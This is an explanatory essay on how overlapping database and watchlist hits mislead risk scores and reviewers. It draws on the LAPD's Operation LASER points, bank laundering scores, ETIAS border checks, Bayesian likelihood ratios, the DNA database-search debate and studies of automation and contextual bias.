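Each input is 1 if the hit is present and 0 if it is not. João then scores 75, because the model has learned to add fewer points for a refusal when the traveller also has a passport hit. Even without the extra term, training tends to reduce the weights of hits that often occur together. More complex models can learn such patterns without a designer specifying them.

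The model learns only the average overlap in its training cases. If the passport reports and refusals in those cases mostly had separate causes, the model will deduct too little from João's score. Training also requires the outcomes of past cases, and an agency rarely learns whether a traveller it refused was dangerous. If the agency trains the model on reviewers' decisions instead, and those reviewers counted related hits twice, the model will learn to do the same.

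None of these methods could distinguish João from a man who had the same three hits for three unrelated reasons, because the inputs for both men are identical. They could only treat the two men differently if the inputs also included where each record came from.

### The "chronic offender" points in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police used the third method, addition, in Operation LASER, a programme against gun and gang violence that began in one part of the city in 2011. By 2018 it covered 16 of the department's 21 areas. Analysts read arrest reports and the cards on which officers recorded whom they had stopped, and then gave points to people they considered worth examining. Each area was supposed to keep a list of at least 12 "chronic offenders", starting with the people who had the most points. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles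 Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the points and the changes that the department made in 2017:

| Criterion | Original points | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on the person's record | 5 for each arrest for a violent crime in the last two years |
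| "Quality police contacts" | 1 for each in the last two years | 1 for each in the last two years |

These criteria overlap. Under the 2017 rules, a man arrested for one armed robbery could get 5 points for the violence and 5 for the gun. An officer's card about the incident could add 1 point and a court's probation order another 5, for a total of 16 points from one event. A man arrested for two unarmed assaults on different days would get 10 points for the arrests. The armed robbery may well be the more serious sign of danger, but the department's system scored it higher by counting one event up to four times.

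The written instructions included no guidance on arrests that prosecutors had rejected or that had not led to a conviction, and no definition of "gang member" or "violent crime." Because each area was supposed to fill a list of 12, someone in a quiet area could qualify with a fairly low score.

When the Office of the Inspector General examined the database, it contained 637 people with scores from 0 to 101. The 112 people with no points were apparently included mainly because some areas selected people recommended by detectives or patrol officers. The programme was meant to find the most violent people in the city, but of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime, and about half had none for a gun-related crime.

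### How a stop could raise the score

The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied the department for two and a half years and described the points in *Big Data Surveillance* (2017). One officer told her that a person got "one point for every police contact", and that colleagues should therefore fill in a card every time they saw someone on the street, rather than waiting two weeks to fill in another. A second officer described stopping a high-scoring man for jaywalking one day and for failing to signal the next, and counted the stops as two points.

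Suppose two men behave the same way, and each has 20 points from his past. One also has five recent police contacts, which bring his total to 25 points and give him the last place on the list. The other has four contacts and just misses it. Officers recognize the first man from a police bulletin and stop him twice a month, while they stop the second man once every two months.

| | Man on the list | Man not on the list |
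|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 25 | 24 |
| New contacts in one year | 24 | 6 |
| Score after one year, if no points expire | 49 | 30 |

The gap between the two men's scores has grown from one point to 19, although both have done the same things. An analyst who sees only the totals would conclude that the department had picked the right man. The two-year limit on contacts eventually stops the gap from growing, but the gap remains as long as the extra stops continue.

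Closer surveillance can raise a score in another way. Officers told Brayne that they sometimes assigned undercover units to watch people with high scores. If police watch one man every day and another hardly at all, they will catch more of the first man's offences, even if both commit the same number. Under the 2017 rules, each arrest for a violent crime added 5 points. Such an arrest, unlike a stop for jaywalking, may be good evidence of danger, but the difference between the two men's scores still partly reflects how closely police watched each of them.

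How often this happened is uncertain. Police staff told the Office of the Inspector General that a "quality" contact was one where the officer's notes showed that a gun was involved, so a stop for jaywalking would normally add no points. But no document the department supplied included that definition, and some people had between 20 and 45 points for contacts. Forty-five gun-related contacts in two years would be about one every 16 days, so at least some analysts probably counted ordinary stops.

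The department's records suggest that many people on the list rarely met the police because of it. Nearly 30% of the 637 people had no recorded updates. Officers who went to check on someone's parole or probation conditions failed to find the person about 70% of the time. Stops made up 14% of all updates and arrests 34%, but in most cases the Office of the Inspector General could not tell whether the programme had caused them. The feedback loop follows from the rules as officers described them to Brayne, but nobody has measured its effect on scores.

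It is also unclear how well the programme worked. The company that helped design it reported that murders in the first area fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But the programme also sent extra patrols to violent streets, so the drop can't show whether the list of offenders helped. The department suspended the list in August 2018 and ended Operation LASER the following year.

### A score that rises after a bank finds nothing

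Many banks give customers a score for the risk of money laundering. A typical formula is a weighted average:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each *s* is the score for one factor, here from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high), and each *w* is that factor's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a newspaper names a fraud suspect who happens to share a shopkeeper's name. The bank's software attaches the article to the shopkeeper's file, and an analyst opens an investigation, finds nothing suspicious and closes it. With invented weights, the score could develop like this:

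| Factor | Weight | Before the article | After the article | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Type of business | 0.20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Banking products | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Press reports | 0.15 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Past investigations | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **2.2** | **2.8** | **3.4** |

If the bank treats every score above 3 as high risk, the shopkeeper becomes a high-risk customer because the bank counted an investigation that found nothing. The bank could easily prevent this mistake by counting only investigations that confirmed a suspicion, and by removing the article once the analyst knew it was about someone else.

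A weighted average can also hide a serious hit, since low scores on the other factors pull the total down. So banks often add a rule that certain findings count as high risk whatever the average. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on money-laundering risk let banks choose their own weights, but the weights may not lower the rating of a customer whom the law always treats as high-risk. Under the guidelines, banks should also understand how their scoring software works and be able to override its results.

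### What the reviewer sees

The way results are displayed can make the same search look more or less alarming. The 2018 ETIAS regulation lists 12 separate database checks for an adult. João has a hit on three of them, and "three hits" sounds worse than "three hits in 12 checks". The other nine, which included checks for entry bans, arrest alerts, overstays and refused visas, found nothing. The regulation requires the file to include a reference to each hit, but has no similar requirement for checks that found nothing. A reviewer who knows the list can work out which checks João passed, but has to remember to do so.

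In some systems, even a search that finds nothing can count against a person. A Los Angeles detective told Brayne that one national database showed how many times other users had searched for a name. The detective considered this useful because the police would not often look up an innocent person, and added, "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught." But the count doesn't include what the searches found. If five officers looked João up because of the same passport report and found nothing else, a sixth would see five earlier searches and might take them for five separate suspicions.

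Operation LASER's bulletins were supposed to show a person's photograph, address, vehicles, arrests, gang membership and latest police contacts. They also had to include a warning that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. But some areas put all their chronic offenders on one sheet and left out details such as the kinds of arrest that had put a person on the list. One area's bulletins included an instruction to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". An officer with such a sheet knew that someone had judged the person dangerous but could do little to check why.

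ETIAS gives its reviewers more information about where a hit comes from. The file names the member state that supplied the data, and a watchlist entry shows when somebody added each item. Reviewers can't tell from these details why the record exists or whether it depends on another one. For João, the best clue is probably in the Entry/Exit System, which stores a letter code for the reason for each refusal, including one for having no valid travel document. A reviewer who saw that code could suspect that the refusal and the passport hit had the same cause. The date would also help, because it would show that Brazil had reported the passport before the officer in Lisbon turned João away.

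Dates also show whether a suspicion is still current. From the start, Los Angeles police counted only contacts from the last two years, but until 2017 a violent crime on someone's record added 5 points no matter how old it was. Their database did not record when a person joined or left the active list, so the Office of the Inspector General could not determine how long people had been on it.

ETIAS has a stricter rule for its own refusals. If a record leads to a refusal and the record's owner later deletes the record, ETIAS must delete the refused application within seven days. If Brazil corrects its mistake after the reviewer has refused João because of his passport, ETIAS must delete that refusal too. The refusal at Lisbon airport is in a different database, which normally keeps it for three years.

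## How much several hits prove together

In the earlier example, one applicant in 10,000 poses a real risk, and each database produces a hit for half of the applicants who do and 1% of those who don't. An applicant with one hit therefore has about a 0.5% chance of posing a risk. Three independent hits raise that to about 93%, while three copies of one record leave it at about 0.5%, even though João's file would look the same in both cases.

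### The combination rule

The rule for combining hits comes from Bayes' theorem. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies to court cases, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For two hits, A and B, the ratio is

P(A and B | risk) / P(A and B | no risk)

where P means "probability" and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of getting both hits is the probability of A times the probability of B among people who already have A. Writing the top and bottom this way splits the ratio into two factors:

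P(A | risk) / P(A | no risk) × P(B | A, risk) / P(B | A, no risk)

The factor for A is its ordinary likelihood ratio. The factor for B compares only people who already have hit A. A third hit, C, adds a factor that compares people who have both A and B:

odds after = odds before × ratio for A × ratio for B given A × ratio for C given A and B

A reviewer can start with any of the hits. The factors may change, but their product doesn't.

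If the hits are independent, knowing about hit A doesn't change the probability of hit B, so each factor no longer depends on the other hits. Each factor is then 50, and three hits change the odds from 1 to 9,999 to 125,000 to 9,999, or about 12.5 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. With two independent hits, the probability is 20%.

The hits have to be independent among people who pose the risk and, separately, among people who do not. Even then, hits in good databases will tend to occur together across all travellers, because people who pose the risk have more of them.

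Evidence of risk can be added on a logarithmic scale, as name-matching programs add their weights. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, uses such a scale. If each step is a factor of ten, an even chance is 0, a traveller starts at −4 and each hit adds 1.7, so three hits bring the total to about +1.1. A risk score that adds fixed points for each hit works the same way, so it can be right for independent hits but not for dependent ones.

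### How dependence changes the result

The table keeps the first hit at a likelihood ratio of 50 and varies only what happens to people who already have it.

| Chance of each further hit, if the person poses the risk | Chance of each further hit, if not | Ratio for each further hit | Probability of risk after three hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% (independent) | 50 | 93% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 33% |
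| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 100% (copies) | 1 | 0.5% |

If the databases share much but not all of their information, dangerous people might have an 80% chance of each further hit and other people a 60% chance. Each further hit is then weak evidence that a person is dangerous, and two together raise the probability only from 0.5% to 0.9%.

The second column matters most, since a change from 1% to 5% there lowers the probability from 93% to 33%. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013), which looks back on 35 years of research into combined evidence, also reports that "exquisitely small changes" in the inputs can change a likelihood ratio drastically.

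Hits that occur together can also be stronger evidence than independent ones, because an active criminal may leave traces in many places. If a dangerous person with one hit has an 80% chance of each further hit, while a harmless person's chance stays at 1%, three hits give a 97% probability that the person is dangerous. When two databases often flag the same people, an agency therefore needs to know whether they do so because of what those people did.

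Hits can be dependent even when no database has copied a record from another. Suppose one harmless person in 100 has a very common name and gets a hit in half of all databases, while the other 99 get hits about 0.5% of the time. The average hit rate for harmless people is still 1%. If the databases were independent, one harmless person in a million would have hits in all three, but the common names raise that to 1,250 in a million. If nothing changes for dangerous people, someone with three hits now has about a 1% probability of being dangerous, instead of 93%.

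Lai and Yanushkevich (2020), in *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy*, used collections of photographs to simulate watchlists. Some people's faces, like common names, easily match those of others. Researchers in the field call these people "wolves" or "lambs", and a "wolf" may match many entries on one watchlist. A reviewer could mistake those matches for several separate reasons for suspicion.

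A Los Angeles prosecutor wrongly treated related features as independent in the 1960s robbery trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins. At his request, a mathematician multiplied assumed frequencies for six features of the robbers, including a man with a beard (one in ten) and a man with a moustache (one in four). The result was that one couple in 12 million would have all six features, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too. The court also objected that nobody had obtained the frequencies by a reliable method.

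### Searches that find nothing

A search without a hit is also evidence. In the running example, a database finds nothing for 50% of people who pose the risk and 99% of those who do not. Finding nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505, which roughly halves the odds that the person poses the risk.

If an agency checks a traveller against eight independent databases and gets two hits and six blanks, the hits multiply the odds that the traveller is dangerous by 2,500, and the blanks divide them by about 60. The resulting probability is about 0.4%, which is lower than for a single hit with the other databases ignored. Dangerous travellers would have four hits on average. Among a million travellers, about 11 dangerous people and 2,636 harmless ones would have exactly two.

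A harmless person has a 7.7% chance of at least one hit in the eight databases (1 − 0.99⁸). A reviewer who sees the hits but not the number of searches can't allow for this.

These results depend on the assumption that every database lists half of all dangerous people. Real databases may list far fewer. The table compares the original rates with a database that produces hits for only 10% of dangerous people and 0.2% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of a hit is still 50, but a search with no hit now reduces the odds that a person is dangerous by only about a tenth.

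| Result, if all searches are independent | Hit rates of 50% and 1% | Hit rates of 10% and 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Two hits, ignoring blanks | 20% | 20% |
| Two hits and six blanks | 0.4% | 12% |
| Three hits and nine blanks | 2.6% | 83% |

João has three hits and nine blanks. Even if his three hits were independent, the probability that he is dangerous could be 2.6% or 83%, depending on how many dangerous people the other nine databases would have flagged. A blank is therefore weak evidence of safety if the database would miss most dangerous people. Blanks can also be dependent. If police have never heard of a smuggler, every database that relies on police reports will return nothing, and a reviewer who counts each blank separately will be too reassured.

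The number of searches matters even more in systems that watch for many weak signals at once. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, the mathematician Marco Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that monitors 1,000 traits, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. The probability that an innocent person would match 15 traits chosen in advance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person matches five on average. Pollanen calculates that it would produce about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

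Pollanen argues that a stricter threshold can't protect such a system for long if the number of traits grows exponentially. For a fixed number of traits, however, it helps a great deal. In the same model, requiring 20 matches instead of 15 would reduce false alerts to about one for every three such cities, although the system would miss more of the people it is meant to find.

When traits depend on one another, a high total is easier to reach by chance. If a person's habits change slowly, Pollanen estimates that a year of daily observations may be worth only about six independent ones. Closer surveillance has a similar effect. In another of Pollanen's examples, a system monitors 100 traits and flags anyone who matches at least three. People in one neighbourhood match each trait 0.5% of the time, and people in a more closely watched one match 2% of the time. If each neighbourhood has 100,000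 innocent residents, the system falsely flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, so a fourfold difference in match rate produces a more than twentyfold difference in false alerts. Pollanen had no data from a working surveillance system and describes the estimates for dependent traits as rough approximations.

### When hits do corroborate each other

In theory, three independent hits with a ratio of 50 each are worth as much as one hit with a ratio of 125,000. According to *A defense of Columbo*, several weaker items can be preferable because doubts about reliability affect them less. Suppose the strong hit occurs for 50% of dangerous people and only four harmless people in a million. If an undetected clerical error produces the same hit for one more harmless person in 1,000, the probability of risk drops from 93% to about 5%. Adding the same error rate to each of the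 three weaker hits lowers the probability only from 93% to 90%, provided that the errors are unrelated. This is probably the best statistical argument for searching several databases.

To get that benefit, the hits need separate identifiers, separate observers and separate events.

Separate identifiers protect against false hits. If one database matches a traveller's name and another his fingerprints, a shared name can't explain both results. If both databases matched the name João Silva, another man with that name could account for both hits. Lai and Yanushkevich cite research in which faces and fingerprints gave independent results, so a man's face can resemble many others without his fingerprints being unusual.

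Separate observers protect against record errors. An officer in Lisbon who found a forged stamp in João's passport would have had evidence that didn't depend on the clerk in Brazil, but the officer who actually refused him entry relied on the clerk's report. Two police forces can also look like separate sources when both have read the same informant's statement.

When hits come from separate events, the suspicion does not rest on one incident. Anis Amri's records came from separate events. The records of the "Phantom of Heilbronn" seemed to as well, but contaminated swabs had caused every match.

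### Suspects found by searching a DNA database

Statisticians have argued since the 1990s about whether a DNA match is weaker evidence when it comes from a database search than when police already suspected the person who matches. In the search case, police have no suspect, so they compare DNA from the crime scene with a database of *n* people and find exactly one match. The probability that an unrelated person would match by chance is *p*.

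The US National Research Council, which advises the American government, thought that finding a DNA match by searching a database weakened the evidence. In 1992 it recommended that laboratories test additional parts of the DNA and that prosecutors present only those results in court. Its 1996 report proposed a correction instead. The report's chapter *Statistical Issues* (National Academies) compares a database search to tossing 20 coins repeatedly. Twenty heads on the first attempt would suggest that the coins are biased, but anyone who repeats the experiment often enough will eventually get 20 heads with fair coins. The chapter therefore multiplies *p*, the probability of a chance match, by the number of profiles searched. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (Pawitan, 2021) illustrates the same intuition with a card trick. It is impressive if a magician sets your card aside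 before you name it, but not if he finds it afterwards by looking through the pack.

The statistician Anders Stockmarr defended the correction in 1999 with likelihood ratios. Nobody had reason to suspect this particular man until the search found him, so Stockmarr tested whether the source of the DNA was somewhere in the database, a hypothesis he could state before the search. A single match then has a likelihood ratio of 1/(*np*).

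Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, argued that searching a database slightly strengthens the evidence against the one man who matches. The court has to decide only about him. Testing other people doesn't raise the probability *p* that he would match by chance, and their failure to match eliminates some of the alternatives. The likelihood ratio for him is therefore slightly higher than 1/*p*.

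Balding and Donnelly supported this by imagining a database of everybody on earth. If only one person matched, that person would have to be the source, barring laboratory error. But the correction would make the match worthless, because a search of everyone is certain to find someone. They also imagined a defence lawyer whose client had become a suspect in the usual way. The lawyer could demand a database search and, if nobody else matched, claim that this weakened the evidence against the client.

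According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Balding later replied to the coin example that repeating the experiment tests one hypothesis many times, while a database search tests a different hypothesis once for each person.

The choice of number can matter greatly in court. In a California case about a 1972 rape, police searched 338,000 profiles and found one match, John Puckett. The prosecution's expert testified that about one white man in 1.1 million would have the same profile. The defence expert, Bicka Barlow, multiplied that frequency by the size of the database and got about one in three.

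Both numbers lead to the same conclusion if each is combined with the right starting odds. *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) gives formulas for checking this. The table applies them to the figures from Puckett's case and an invented population of two million men. This population includes everyone in the database, and each man in it was equally likely to be the source before the search.

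| | Is Puckett the source? | Is the source in the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the search | 1 to 1,999,999 | 338,000 to 1,662,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of one match | about 1.3 million | about 3.3 |
| Odds after the search | about 0.66 to 1 | about 0.66 to 1 |
| Probability after the search | about 40% | about 40% |

These questions are very different before the search, but they have the same answer afterwards because Puckett is the only man in the database who could be the source. The 40% also makes sense without the formulas, since about 1.5 of the 1,662,000 men outside the database should match by chance, which makes Puckett one of about 2.5 candidates.

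The police would therefore need other evidence, such as where he was living in 1972. Balding and Donnelly agree that the whole case against someone found by a search may be much weaker than usual, because there may be little evidence apart from the DNA.

Balding and Donnelly are right about how strongly a match points to one man, and Storvik and Egeland report that most specialists agree. But *DNA database matches* (2020) makes a practical case for sometimes reporting the other number. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, so an expert can consider which question the court has asked and which ratio is closer to the final odds. In this example, a juror who mistook the ratio for the final odds would be wrong by a factor of five if given 3.3 and by a factor of two million if given 1.3 million.

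The worst mistake is to take the likelihood ratio from one column and the starting odds from the other. Pawitan's proposed "total likelihood ratio" multiplies 1/*p* by the odds that the source is in the database. Pawitan treats the result as a likelihood ratio, but anyone who read it as odds would put the odds that Puckett was the source at about 224,000 to 1 instead of 0.66 to 1.

### What carries over to watchlists

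A DNA search compares one crime with many people, while a watchlist search compares one person with many records. Balding and Donnelly also consider a DNA search that works like a watchlist search, where police compare one man's DNA with samples from many unsolved crimes and match him to one. The number of crimes the police checked makes almost no difference to the strength of that match.

A border reviewer could overestimate the chance that João is the smuggler in the Europol file by starting from the wrong probability. In the earlier matching example, his match had a ratio of about 43,000, the database held 100,000 records and one applicant in 100 really had a record there. Before the match is counted, the probability that João is the man in this particular record is one in 100 divided by 100,000, or one in ten million. Multiplying that by 43,000 gives about 0.4%, as in the earlier example.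 A reviewer who instead multiplies odds of about 1 to 100 by 43,000 would conclude that João is almost certainly the smuggler, because one in 100 is the probability that he has any record in the database, not this particular one.

The reviewer could instead ask whether the hit makes it more likely that João has any record in the database. *Forensic Identification* (2012), a study of DNA searches for relatives, gives a test for this. If every entry is equally likely beforehand to be the person's, a search result is evidence that the person is in the database only when the average likelihood ratio across all entries is above 1. For João, the average is about 0.57. Coincidence alone should produce about two matches, and the search found only one. If anything, the result is slight evidence that he has no record.

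The dispute matters less with modern DNA tests because coincidental matches are so rare. With a match probability of one in a trillion and a million profiles, dividing the likelihood ratio by the database size still leaves a million. Pollanen concludes that Balding is right when coincidences are rare and Stockmarr when they are common. The Puckett figures suggest otherwise, since both methods give the same final odds even though coincidences are fairly common. Rare coincidences only make choosing the wrong ratio less harmful. Names and travel patterns produce far more coincidences than DNA, so that mistake does more harm when reviewing watchlist hits.

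### Methods for dependent hits

Juchli (2016), in *Combining Evidence*, observed that researchers knew much less about drawing conclusions from several items of evidence than from single ones. Several methods exist, but they differ in how much an agency needs to know to use them.

**Grouping by source** is the simplest method. The agency groups hits that come from the same record or event, counts each group once and multiplies the groups' ratios. João's passport hit and refusal form one group, and the Europol hit forms another. With a ratio of 50 for each group, the probability falls from 93% to 20%, before the reviewer allows for his common name or the blank searches.

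Grouping hits by source report requires each record to have an identifier for the report it came from, or at least a date and a reason that a reviewer can trace. The agency doesn't have to estimate how often hits occur together, but grouping treats every hit as either a copy or fully independent. If the officer in Lisbon had also noticed something suspicious in João's answers, counting the refusal as a copy would ignore that evidence.

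**Bayesian networks** can deal with partial dependence. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) describes them as diagrams whose points represent hypotheses and evidence and whose arrows show which points influence others. Each point has a table of probabilities that depend on the points with arrows leading to it. A computer then works out how new information changes the other probabilities.

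The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras aimed at the same place. If one records a passer-by who happens to look like the defendant, the other will probably record him too. A Bayesian network represents this dependence with an arrow between the two recordings, so the second adds little or no evidence once the first is known.

João's network would have an arrow from the passport report to the refusal. If officers refuse 90% of travellers whose passports appear as stolen, whether or not those travellers are dangerous, the refusal's ratio given the passport hit is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, so the refusal adds no evidence. If Brazil confirms the typing error, the network lowers the weight of both hits, while the points system described earlier would remove the 30 points for the passport but keep the 20 for the refusal.

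The case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died in England in the 1990s, shows how large a correction for shared causes can be. A paediatrician put the chance of one natural cot death in such a family at one in 8,543 and squared this to get one in 73 million for two. He had ignored the genes and living conditions that the brothers shared. A jury convicted Clark of murder, but an appeal court later reversed the conviction. The researchers Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built a network in which the cause of the first death influenced the probable cause of the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trial evidence raised the probability of guilt in their model from about 8% to 70%. New evidence at the appeal that one of the boys had been ill lowered it to about 0.5%.

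A network needs far more information than grouping does, but much less than listing every combination of hits. Twelve searches can produce 4,096 different patterns of hits and blanks. If each hit depends only on whether the person is dangerous and on one other hit, the network needs at most 48 probabilities for the hits. Some of these will be guesses, so analysts should try a range of values and see whether the conclusion changes. Di Bello (2026), in *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence*, adds that networks represent many kinds of legal reasoning well but don't represent some common ones well.

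The agency can count how often hits occur together using only its own search results and an estimate of the base rate. Because almost everyone is harmless, it can learn how hits overlap among harmless people without knowing who is dangerous. In the example with chances of 80% and 60%, about 3,630 of a million applicants would have all three hits, compared with only about 14 if the databases were independent, so the agency would see the overlap immediately.

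The count also puts an upper limit on the probability that someone with all three hits poses the risk. Only 100 of the million applicants pose it, so even if all 100 were among the 3,630, the probability would be less than 3%. An agency that didn't know the base rate could repeat the calculation with the highest number it considered plausible. If that number were 500, the limit would still be below 14%.

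## How hits affect a reviewer's first judgement

The reviewer will see three hits in João's file, form an impression of how dangerous he is, and go on to the next file, probably without calculating a likelihood ratio. Researchers have studied three biases that could make João look more dangerous than the evidence justifies.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, or failing to look for evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias would accept João's match with the Europol file because a computer found it, without wondering how many other men are called João Silva.

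Contextual bias is the influence of irrelevant information on a judgement. The reviewer should decide whether João is the man in the Europol file by comparing names, dates and other identifying details. The stolen-passport hit is almost irrelevant to that question, but it could make the two records seem more alike.

Correlation neglect means treating signals that share a source as if they were independent. A reviewer makes this mistake by counting the passport report and the refusal at Lisbon airport as two separate reasons for suspicion.

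Extra hits affect each bias differently. The table uses the earlier example, in which one applicant in 10,000 poses a risk and each independent hit has a likelihood ratio of 50. It assumes that automation bias makes every hit seem twice as strong as it is, and that contextual bias does the same to every hit after the first. The percentages are each reviewer's estimate of the probability that the applicant poses a risk.

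| Reviewer | One hit | Three independent hits | Three copies of one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.5% | 93% | 0.5% |
| Automation bias | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Contextual bias | 0.5% | 98% | 2% |
| Correlation neglect | 0.5% | 93% | 93% |

The doubling is an invented figure, but a larger exaggeration would not change the pattern much. If automation bias made a record seem ten times as strong as it is, a reviewer who saw three copies of it would still put the probability at only about 5%. Correlation neglect causes a much larger error when the hits are copies, but no error when they are independent.

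The table leaves out what the hits are about, which matters for contextual bias. One link to organised crime may influence a reviewer's view of a file more than three overstays would. The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers allow for the base rate.

### When the computer answers first

Most experiments on automation bias in identity checks use faces, because the researchers know for certain which photographs show the same person. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of faces. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the photographs showed different people to absolutely certain that they showed the same person. One group worked without help. The others saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from either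 a computer or a human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

The labels moved the ratings by about one step on the scale. The volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as people who saw no labels, so they were still looking at the faces. But they needed less resemblance to accept a match when the label was "same".

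The labels had the same influence whether they supposedly came from a computer or a human, even though the volunteers trusted humans less. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to follow any answer already given. João's reviewer sees a match that a computer found and that ETIAS Central Unit staff have already looked at.

However, people don't follow such answers consistently. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which adults in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces on their own and then another 84 with a facial recognition system's answer on the screen. The real system had judged every pair correctly, so Carragher and Hancock changed some of its answers to create errors. The table shows results from three experiments in which they told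 participants how accurate the system was.

| System | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 98% | 75% | 83% |
| Accurate | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Accurate, but wrong on easy pairs | 90% | 75% | 83% |
| Poor | 55% | 74% | 74% |

The good systems helped people, but people using them still did worse than the systems alone. The very accurate system made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while the people who used it made about 14 on average. At most two of those 14 could have come from accepting a wrong answer, so in the other 12 or so, people rejected a correct answer even though they knew the system was right 98% of the time.

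Participants also accepted wrong answers. When the very accurate system wrongly labelled two different people "same", the share of participants who judged the pair correctly fell by about 15 percentage points. In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the system wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. They expected participants to catch these obvious errors and so outperform the system. But accuracy on these easy pairs fell when the system was wrong, and participants again did worse than the system alone.

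The poor system did no harm, even when participants in a repeat experiment did not know how bad it was. They apparently noticed that its answers often contradicted what they could see. João's reviewer will find it harder to notice wrong answers, because the reviewer has no faces to compare and is unlikely to learn that a refusal was wrong.

The participants in both studies were members of the public with nothing at stake. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), the full report behind a 2012 journal article, describes a more realistic test with 23 qualified fingerprint examiners. Examiners normally search a database for a print from a crime scene, and the software returns a list of similar prints, with the most similar first. The researchers slipped altered lists into the examiners' normal work without telling them. In the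 first experiment, the researchers put the correct print at or near the top of some lists and at or near the bottom of others, and left it out of most. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons.

The examiners missed the correct print about 27% of the time, and its position made no clear difference overall. They missed it in 26% of cases when it was first and 26% when it was last. But they spent longer on the print at the top, and when they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss the correct one if it was lower down.

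The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of prints in the first two places on a list. Dror and Wertheim thought 37 of these might be slips, such as clicking the wrong button, because the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top. The software had put the most similar prints there, and those are the easiest to mistake for a match, so this pattern is not clear proof of bias. But in a second experiment, the researchers put some lists in random order, and the false identifications again clustered near the top.

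Changing the software's similarity scores had no clear overall effect on how often examiners missed the correct print. A print's rank seems to have mattered more to these examiners than its score, and rank had a clearer effect on how long they looked at a print than on what they decided. If hits work similarly, the top hit in João's file will get the most attention. That would help him if the top hit were the refusal and the reviewer looked up the reason for it, but not if it were the match with the smuggler.

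### When the file describes the person

Forensic examiners often know things about a suspect that should not affect their work. In an early and very small experiment, researchers asked fingerprint examiners to judge prints they had already judged in past cases, but told them that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. A partial match on a common name is difficult to judge, and other researchers have found that this kind of information has more influence when the comparison is difficult.

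Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of a computer's confidence and a suspect's past in the same study, with 149 American adults. In each of two tasks, participants saw a surveillance camera picture of a robber and three faces that a facial recognition search had supposedly found. None of the three was the robber. Participants rated how much each face resembled the robber's and then chose the culprit or "none of them".

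In one task, the faces had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, each face came with a fact about the man: he had committed similar crimes, been in prison when this crime took place, or served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and facts at random.

| What participants saw beside the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of wrong identifications in that task |
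|---|---|---|
| Confidence score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Confidence score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Confidence score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they accused. The label saying a man had a criminal past had a much smaller effect on the similarity ratings, yet 43 of the 84 participants who accused someone chose the man with that label. One would expect 28 if the labels made no difference.

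These results may overstate the bias. Participants had to choose the man they believed had committed the crime, and a history of similar crimes is some evidence of guilt. A participant who found all three faces equally similar could reasonably have used it to decide. The similarity ratings are a better test of bias because a man's criminal record is irrelevant to how similar his face is. The difference in ratings between similar past crimes and Coast Guard service was only 0.39 points, and the overall effect of the three facts narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

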